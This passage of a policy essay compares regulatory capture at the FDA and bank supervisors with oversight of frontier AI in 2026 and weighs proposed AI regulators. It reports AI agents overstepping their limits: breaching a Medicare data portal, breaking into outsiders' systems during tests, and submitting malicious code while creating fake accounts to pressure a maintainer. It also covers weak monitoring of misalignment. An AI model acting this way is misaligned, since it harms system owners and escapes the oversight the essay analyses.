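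The harm is more likely to come in later cases. Officials who approved a drug risk embarrassment (R in the formula) if they later act against it. Prasad had not approved Elevidys, so he did not face that risk, but he still lost his job for ten days. Other officials may now expect to lose theirs if they make a safety request that upsets patients or the president's allies, and so may wait for more proof before making one.

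### The FDA in 2026

The FDA has since had little stable leadership. Prasad left for good at the end of April 2026, while under investigation over workplace conduct. The commissioner, Marty Makary, stepped down on 12 May, after 13 months of upheaval, disputes over drug approvals and tension with the White House (Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reports that Makary has since said tobacco companies used their connections in the administration to press for approval of fruit-flavoured vapes. But Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought management style and hiring choices may have been to blame.

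In November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace Makary after senators who oppose abortion asked for assurances. It named Sara Brenner, an ally of the health secretary, as acting commissioner. An acting head can usually serve only 210 days. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, worried that the health secretary could influence a series of temporary heads more easily than a confirmed one.

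Turnover also slows safety work. From the start of 2025 until Makary left, at least ten people held the top posts at the two centres that review medicines, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. The directors before the current ones averaged less than three and a half months in the job. The Elevidys review took about five months from the FDA's first public notice to the new label, so a typical director would not have stayed for all of it. Both centres now have permanent directors, and companies report more confidence in the agency, but hiring is slow and morale is still low.

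Finley (2026) argues in *Worst of Both Worlds* that industry user fees give companies influence over the FDA's approvals but leave the agency exposed to political dysfunction.

### Direction and interference

Voters cannot dismiss a drug reviewer or a bank examiner, so they control regulators through the people they elect. Expertise alone cannot settle how much danger a country should accept in return for faster treatments or cheaper loans. In *Executive Capture of Agency Decisionmaking* (2022), the legal scholar Whelan distinguishes between influence on the FDA from outside the government and interference by the executive in the agency's scientific decisions. It is hard to say which political decisions count as interference.

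The threshold formula suggests that elected governments may, within the law, set F and M, the harm done by a false alarm and by a miss, because these are partly matters of value. The probability of harm, p, is a matter of evidence, and a minister's wishes have no bearing on it. The earlier examples counted a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9, which gives a threshold of 10%. A government that cares more about access to new drugs might count a false alarm as 3, which would raise the threshold to 25%. If the regulator's scientists think the chance of harm is 40%, the regulator should still act. A minister who wants the drug left alone would have to get the scientists to lower their estimate, which is plainly interference, or count a false alarm as more than 6. The minister can argue for the higher value, but should do so openly and apply it to similar drugs.

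Political direction is therefore easier to defend when it is general, public and given before anyone knows which firm will benefit. Brown's speeches on light-touch regulation pass this test, although the policy turned out badly. Johnson's argument about the right to try a treatment was a legitimate view about F, but removing an official over one drug, if Politico's sources are right, was not a legitimate way to apply it. If Makary's account is right, pressure to approve particular vapes also fails the test, because American law requires the FDA to judge whether selling a tobacco product is appropriate for protecting public health.

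Budgets are harder to classify, because a legislature is entitled to decide what a regulator can spend, but that decision also affects how much the regulator will find out. One person was supervising the investment banks of both RBS and Barclays, so problems at RBS's could go unnoticed without anyone suppressing a finding. A government that chooses a small regulator should at least say which risks it expects the regulator to miss.

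### Fixed terms, published reasons and single-purpose mandates

One remedy is to give a regulator's leaders fixed terms and let a president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court mostly ruled this out in the United States on 29 June 2026, when it decided 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without such a reason, overturning a precedent from 1935 (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling left a small exception for any agency that exercises no executive power, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). In a separate case, the court let a Federal Reserve governor stay in office while lower courts consider her dismissal, so the Fed keeps its special position for now.

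The FDA's commissioner never had this protection. Seven former commissioners want the FDA to become an independent agency, but the ruling makes it doubtful that independence would stop a president from dismissing its head. Citeline's *US FDA Independence May Be In The Eye Of The Beholder* warns that independence might also replace one kind of political influence with another. *Evaluating the Case Against FDA Independence* (Zettler and Sachs, 2026) suggests that Congress might be able to shield career scientists' decisions without redesigning the whole agency.

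Fixed terms also help only officials who want to act. The Fed is the most independent regulator in the United States, yet it was slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank. McCarthy was not resisting Blair in 2005, so more job security would not have led him to assign a bigger team to RBS.

Requiring published reasons could work even where a president can dismiss any official. A minister who wanted a regulator to act differently in a particular case would have to say so in writing, and the regulator would publish the instruction with its own scientists' assessment. The government would keep its authority but could not use it in secret. This would have answered the question that ESMA could not settle about the telephone calls between BaFin and the ministry. In 2011 the FSA's board made a smaller proposal of this kind, recommending that minutes of its meetings record the substance of each debate as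 well as the decision. But officials often guess what a government wants, which leaves no instruction to publish. Regulators would therefore also have to publish their reasons for closing a serious case without action, with a delay where disclosure might start a run on a bank.

A single-purpose mandate removes some of that guesswork, because officials who answer only for safety have less reason to think about an industry's growth. The FSA's board blamed part of the agency's failure on having one team check both a bank's soundness and its treatment of customers, since customers' complaints seemed more urgent while the economy was calm. In 1974 Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation because one commission had been doing both. But a later legislature can add the second purpose back. Britain did so for its bank supervisors ten years after creating the PRA, and in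 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

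## How AI is overseen in late 2026, and which of these weaknesses it shares

Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses advanced AI models as the FDA licenses drugs. American oversight of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, consists mainly of voluntary promises, a few new state laws and tests that the companies allow outsiders to run. The EU's regulator has real powers, but they are new. AI oversight therefore has no long record of officials failing to act on evidence, and it can be compared with drug and banking regulation mainly in how evidence reaches officials and what they could do with it.

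### Rules and institutes

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure managers fix any problems. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be policing each other. The accord sets no penalties, and according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it does not specify who will choose the auditors.

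Three states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws mostly require disclosure, and a company does not need a state's permission to release a model.

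The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In serious cases it can order a company to withdraw a model. No American agency has a comparable standing power over AI models.

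Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for dangerous abilities. Both belong to government departments, and neither can compel access to a model or block its release. The British institute grew out of a task force that started in 2023 with £100 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American body in 2024, less than a tenth of what the FDA's Office of New Drugs spent in 2005.

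### Evidence that the companies hold

Bank examiners can demand a bank's files, but outsiders who assess an AI company generally see only what it chooses to show them. In at least one documented case, this affected what the public knew.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version,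 that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anyone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. Suppose the chance of a serious danger is 5% based on the public evidence, and 15% once the withheld examples are included. An official who acts when the chance reaches 10% would act only after seeing the withheld examples. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency finds the proof and may hide it, whereas here the company holds the proof and decides how much of it the public sees.

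In a later study, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers go faster.

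That is a reasonable worry, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that safety advocates want to slow. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking an important result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon published richer data about itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. The companies may differ, or their methods may, but outsiders can't tell which without the redacted evidence. A regulator could read such evidence in confidence, as bank examiners do, although confidentiality also hid the Federal Reserve's slow response to problems at Silicon Valley Bank until the bank failed.

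### Late discovery and late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

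Late notice is therefore documented too, but a three-month gap can occur because a company didn't notice an incident or because it noticed and didn't tell anyone. Reporting deadlines help only in the second case.

An AI company can take months to discover an incident involving its own models, as Anthropic did in 2026. In July the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth case from January, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic disclosed this case on 9 September, about eight months after it happened but only weeks after finding it. The company then searched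 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

A 72-hour deadline running from the day of discovery could have saved at most a few weeks of those eight months. The prospect of an outside review helped more, because preparing for it exposed the gap in the first search. But outsiders could not easily have done the search themselves. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and six people spending a minute on each would need about 13 years to read them. Anthropic had Claude review them instead.

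Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had a longer gap. The Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that they did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there. A setting meant for employees had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 as suspicious. The company found no clear malicious use.

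Anthropic disclosed this in its August report, about four months after discovering it. Its February report, published while the filters were still off, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic did not yet know about the fault, but a regulator relying on that report would still have been misled. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems were now more likely.

The American laws would cover only some of these events. SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or catastrophic harm, or by a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify, and reports go to Californian officials, not to the foreign government whose system a model has entered. Drug regulators collect reports of harm more widely because one patient's reaction may be the first sign of a larger problem,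 and a minor break-in may be too.

### Access by permission

METR can study a company's internal models only if the company agrees, and the legal terms vary. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or cut any part of it, but it did neither and asked only for minor changes. For the November study, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions. Anthropic is now giving six METR staff access similar to that of employees.

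Anthropic has compared this arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas big banks get whole teams. Large teams do not guarantee good supervision, as the failures of American bank examiners before 2008 showed. The more important difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. An evaluator that expects to need an AI company's permission for access again next year has a reason to be tactful, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision had a reason to keep Washington Mutual happy.

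No one has shown that METR has softened a finding for this reason, and its published record suggests it has not. In the spring of 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR kept its access afterwards and later received more. An earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a company that refused to take part in future would attract attention. That gives METR some leverage, as long as the company's competitors keep cooperating.

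Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' goodwill, yet it published an account of an embarrassing incident in its own testing. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) described what the model had done, although the institute had left the model connected to the internet. An agency concerned mainly with protecting its reputation, or its relations with Anthropic, would have had good reason not to publish.

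The dependence on access is documented, but any resulting leniency is only suspected. User fees and their deadlines are largely absent so far, because governments fund both institutes. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. The accord could bring back the problem in another form, because it allows companies to hire and pay their own auditors. If they do, a strict auditor could lose clients, much as a strict bank regulator could lose banks.

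### Limits that a company can move

Frontier developers usually say in advance which abilities in a model would call for stronger precautions, but they write these thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers models that can replace scarce human experts, so a model could plausibly meet the old description but not the new one.

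METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had reached one of these limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Silicon Valley Bank also changed how it measured a risk after breaching its own limit, but bankers had understood that risk for decades. People who write thresholds for AI are guessing about abilities that no model yet has, so they will get some of them wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's changes to its safety policy, including the removal of its unilateral promises to slow down or stop, as necessary flexibility. It is documented that a company can move its own limits, but the suspicion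 that Anthropic did so to avoid their consequences is unproven. Such suspicions would be easier to settle if an outside body had to approve each change before it took effect.

It is harder to judge whether AI oversight shares the weakness of unenforced findings. METR's criticism in the spring resembled a supervisory finding, except that no official had a duty to follow it up. The Federal Reserve failed to use powers it had, but US officials usually have no power to act on findings about AI.

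### Jobs, friendships and donors

Few people understand frontier AI, and they move between companies, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He still advises the agency while sitting on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Cédric O, France's former digital minister, became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and one of its shareholders.

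METR disclosed that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the November study during the project. The researcher declined, and METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must step aside. METR said none of its employees owned shares in Anthropic at the time, but acknowledged that some have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra is married to Christiano. A METR staff member told Mother Jones that the group thinks it extremely important to minimise such pressures, so it refuses the companies' money.

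These ties are well documented, but there is no good evidence that they have made anyone lenient. Christiano has said publicly that AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as next year and that companies should probably slow down now, which does not seem intended to please AI companies. However, public statements are a poor test of leniency. Patent examiners favoured future employers in small decisions that few people saw. The nearest equivalents here would be decisions to accept a redaction or drop a line of questioning, which nobody has studied.

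A shared outlook could also lead to false alarms. Many evaluators and company employees believe that AI will soon transform the world, and this belief may lead them to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of rapid progress. Kwak's account of cultural capture applies to this kind of agreement too. Sceptics of METR's November study complained that it left out too much to be convincing.

### Political reluctance

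In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House adviser on AI, said that a central agency requiring lawyers before a company could release a model was "never, never going to happen under President Trump". The blogger thezvi, who quoted the interview in *AI #176 Part 2*, complained that the alternative was a series of arbitrary decisions. Trump took the same position as Krishnan in his remarks about the accord in September. There is no doubt that these officials are reluctant to create a regulator, because they said so themselves. Britain's government has also delayed its planned AI bill.

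But the administration has also intervened faster than most of the regulators in this history. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, but soon lifted the restriction after negotiating with the company. The government also used emergency powers and export controls to hold up other advanced models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public in July after a delay. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contain and disclose incidents, and that it plans to compel testimony. Unlike METR, the commission can question a company without its permission.

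These actions show that a government without a dedicated regulator can still act within weeks, but not that it acts on the right cases. When officials settle a restriction in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the company removed a danger or just made a good argument or offered a useful concession.

Export controls on AI chips, which Commerce also enforces, provide the most worrying example of possible industry pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. The timing is suspicious, but a transfer to prosecutors could also mean officials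 were taking the case more seriously. In November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies.

However, politicians may soon face more pressure to act on AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. In Peltzman's terms, politicians now have more to lose by not acting.

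### Two opposite charges of capture

Critics accuse leading AI companies both of seeking strict rules and of preventing them. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was harming start-ups. The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson has also accused the leading companies of wanting rules that shut out rivals. Their argument is essentially Stigler's theory. Safety rules have fixed costs, so a $5 million audit would take 1% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but 0.01% if it is $50 billion.

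AI Central applies the argument to the September accord. The signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees, so they would comply from the start if Congress later turned the accord into law. Smaller companies and those that publish their models for anyone to download would have to build all this from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

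Anthropic replied to Sacks that it had supported exempting small companies. SB 53 places its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company trying to suppress start-ups would be unlikely to want that threshold, though it does not protect middle-sized rivals. The accord is also poor evidence for this charge because, as AI Central itself points out, its terms are weaker than what the companies had publicly demanded and are not binding.

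The opposite charge is corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, or about rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues governments consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews help identify how companies might influence policy, but 17 people's opinions cannot show how often that influence succeeds. Experts who were less worried about capture may also have been less willing to take part.

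Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map the problem more systematically in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or disputed interpretation of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. One of the arguments that most often accompanied them was that regulation stifles innovation.

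The number counts descriptions of mechanisms in news coverage, not decisions that companies changed, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Some items would not count as capture under a narrower definition. A company that breaks copyright law may be behaving badly without having influenced any regulator, and one that says regulation harms innovation may be lobbying or may be right.

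*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material, and found less cause for concern. It examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten American agencies. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies dominate through public comments alone. But it did not measure what officials did with the comments, and it could not cover private meetings. Companies may also cite little because they don't need to persuade anyone in writing.

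The most recent accusation concerns a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, argued that the bill would override important parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi compared it with a rival bill in Congress and thought it was stronger in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill at all.

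Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but rejected the broader criticism. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, he said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed, had delayed general release of its Mythos models from February until June at great commercial cost, and had called publicly for government power to block releases. These sacrifices are evidence against the idea that the company opposes all limits on itself, but they do not show whether the draft bill would have been good for the public, since a company can support one strict law and try to replace another.

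Neither charge yet passes Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires that the industry has moved policy away from the public interest. The claim about shutting out rivals fails because hardly any rule keeps a competitor out. Anthropic's draft bill is evidence of what the company wanted, but it has not moved policy because Congress has not passed it.

The claim about weakening has better examples. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that cut that maximum to $1 million. This clearly moved policy in the direction the industry wanted. But the new fine matched California's, and a governor could reasonably want the two states' laws to agree. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that Hochul would have accepted the higher fines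 without the lobbying, and an argument that higher fines were better for the public. The argument is not difficult to make, because $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

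## Proposed AI regulators tested against the record

Americans who want a national AI regulator mostly propose one of three designs. In the first, a private body funded by the industry would test models under a government agency's supervision. In the second, companies would need government approval before releasing a model, as drug companies do before selling a medicine. In the third, companies would decide for themselves whether to release a model, but the law would require audits and incident reports. Each resembles an arrangement governments have already tried with drugs or finance.

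### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, who must join and fund it. It writes rules for brokers, examines them and disciplines them, and the SEC supervises it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

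The body would get most of its money from industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. It would test the most capable models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, for attempts to get around safeguards, and for signs of deception. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

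Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But on 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) still listed it among ideas people had suggested.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a government version that would report to the SEC. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July, and officials had not decided how to fund it, what tests it would use or what the SEC would do.

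The most detailed version is *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) by Mark Thomas, who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold only a handful of models have reached, would have to join. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. If the body failed to write a rule its government supervisor had asked for, the supervisor could impose its own.

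Hassabis's voluntary stage would repeat a weakness of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from Washington Mutual, a bank that could leave its supervision, for 12 to 15% of its budget. If five developers split the cost equally, each would supply 20% of the new body's budget, and any of them could stop submitting models. Compulsory membership would remove the threat of leaving. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for a precise plan for moving from the voluntary stage to the compulsory one.

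Thomas also proposes reducing each developer's influence by charging the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would help, although Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models.

Thirty days is a short time for a review. Four METR researchers needed 11 weeks to study one question about Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. The FDA has six to ten months to review a new drug, and even those deadlines may lead to rushed approvals. In Hassabis's voluntary stage, a company could release a model when the thirty days ran out, even if the testers hadn't finished, just as Merrell could have sold thalidomide if Frances Kelsey had let sixty days pass. In the compulsory stage, the company would have to wait for the testers.

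Hassabis says much less about what happens after release, when most of the delays in drug regulation occurred. Developers would work with the body on "critical post-release vulnerabilities", but he does not explain who could restrict a model or on what evidence. The body would also have to admit a mistake to restrict a model it had passed. Thomas deals with this better. The staff who examine companies would be separate from those who design the tests, and they would check how companies monitor their models after release. The supervisor could also enforce the rules itself if the body did not.

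A second enforcer is useful only if it can see the evidence. The FDIC might have acted sooner on Washington Mutual, but the OTS would not let it examine the bank's loan files. An AI supervisor would therefore need its own legal right to see the evidence, whatever the industry body thought of the case.

A suitable supervisor is hard to find. The SEC has long experience with self-regulatory organisations, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The agency's inexperienced examiners failed to check Madoff's trades, and dangerous AI abilities would be harder to verify. Thomas prefers the Commerce Department, which houses the AI testing centre CAISI, but admits that the department traditionally promotes industry. Britain's FSA had a milder duty of that kind and neglected its largest banks. CAISI has also been unstable. Kahn reports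 that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic.

### FINRA's own record

FINRA's board has 12 seats for members of the public, ten for the industry and one for its chief executive. The public majority goes back to 1996, when the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and that traders there had too much influence over how it enforced the rules. The settlement required the predecessor to give independent members a larger role in running it.

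In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors hold the majority on its board again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). They would outnumber public governors by one or two, and could also hold majorities on the nominating and regulatory policy committees. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest disappeared when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that an industry majority would give the board more expertise. The audit committee would keep its public majority, and professional staff would still decide whom to pursue.

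Thomas cited FINRA's public majority as a model only three months before FINRA asked the SEC for permission to give it up. FINRA's reasons are respectable, and the SEC may refuse. But if Congress wants an AI body to have an independent majority, it should require one by statute, so that a sympathetic supervisor cannot later remove the requirement at the body's request.

Critics say FINRA is already too lenient. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. Kahn also cites a consultancy's study of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no one in the first year, although the consultancy thought at least 13 firms deserved it. The consultancy advises lawyers in securities cases, so it is not neutral.

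FINRA brought 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, but its actions against small firms rose 27% to 103, according to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*. Stigler would have predicted this of a body that large firms dominate, but small firms may have broken more rules that year. In June 2026, two outside experts made 24 recommendations on enforcement, many of which would address brokers' complaints, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. One would stop FINRA from investigating some violations more than five years old.

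The failure most relevant to safety warnings involved Allen Stanford, a financier who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. FINRA's 2009 review found that at least five sources had given it credible information between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be a fraud. Its staff did not follow this up properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within FINRA's authority. Britain's FCA made much the same mistake with London Capital and Finance a decade later. An AI oversight body that covers only "frontier" models could easily dismiss a warning about a weaker model made dangerous by added tools.

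In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that a self-regulatory body could be only one part of AI regulation, and fears that it would favour the leading companies. Congress came to a similar view about stockbrokers in 1975, when, according to the Cato Institute, gaps in self-regulation led it to give the SEC more power to change the self-regulators' rules and to enforce the law directly. Some members of the House now want to give FINRA's powers to the SEC, although The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* notes that the SEC lost hundreds of employees last year and may not have the capacity for the extra work.

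Courts might also rule against an AI body on this model. WLF, a legal group that favours free markets, argues that FINRA breaches the constitution's rules on appointing officials (WLF, 2026). In November 2024 three federal judges barred FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. If the same rule applied to an AI body, it could not impose its most severe penalty in an emergency unless its supervisor could review the decision within hours.

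### Five questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, think that a body like FINRA could work but that its designers have left five questions open:

- Can it be independent if the industry pays for it?
- How will it protect findings that are themselves national secrets?
- Why should other countries and the public trust it?
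- Will it have guaranteed access to models, and enough people able to test them?
- How can it measure safety when there is no settled science for doing so?

To protect independence, the proposal would keep industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, while research institutes and public-interest groups would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit to providing both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally. A company could then no longer withdraw permission after a harsh report, as it can with METR.

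However, someone else would have to pay for the standards, and Congress gave CAISI at most $10 million in 2024. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so that is enough to hire about ten for a year. A regulator with too few people to understand what it is examining would repeat the FSA's failure in supervising RBS, even if no company funded it.

### Approval before release

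If companies needed approval before releasing each model, the public would not be exposed to a model while the regulator was still asking questions about it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes this control over entry to the market as the FDA's greatest strength. Drug companies run expensive trials because they cannot sell a drug without them, so the approval requirement produces evidence that would otherwise not exist.

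Daniel Carpenter, one of the scholars behind the test for capture and the studies of FDA deadlines, looked at the same idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They warn that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

- It is hard to say what the product is. A pill stays the same after approval, but a model's users can retrain it or connect it to new tools.
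- Nobody can list all the harms a model might do, let alone estimate how likely they are.
- Harm may spread from one system to others, whereas a drug mostly harms the person who takes it.
- Several companies may share responsibility, because one trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells the service.

Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, but they suggest that governments first learn from lighter forms of regulation and develop better tests. This is sensible if the tests improve before the models become much more dangerous, which nobody can guarantee.

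Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, published a more ambitious plan in October 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter, as a bank does. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before releasing them. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order a system to shut down. The plan is an outline, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company".

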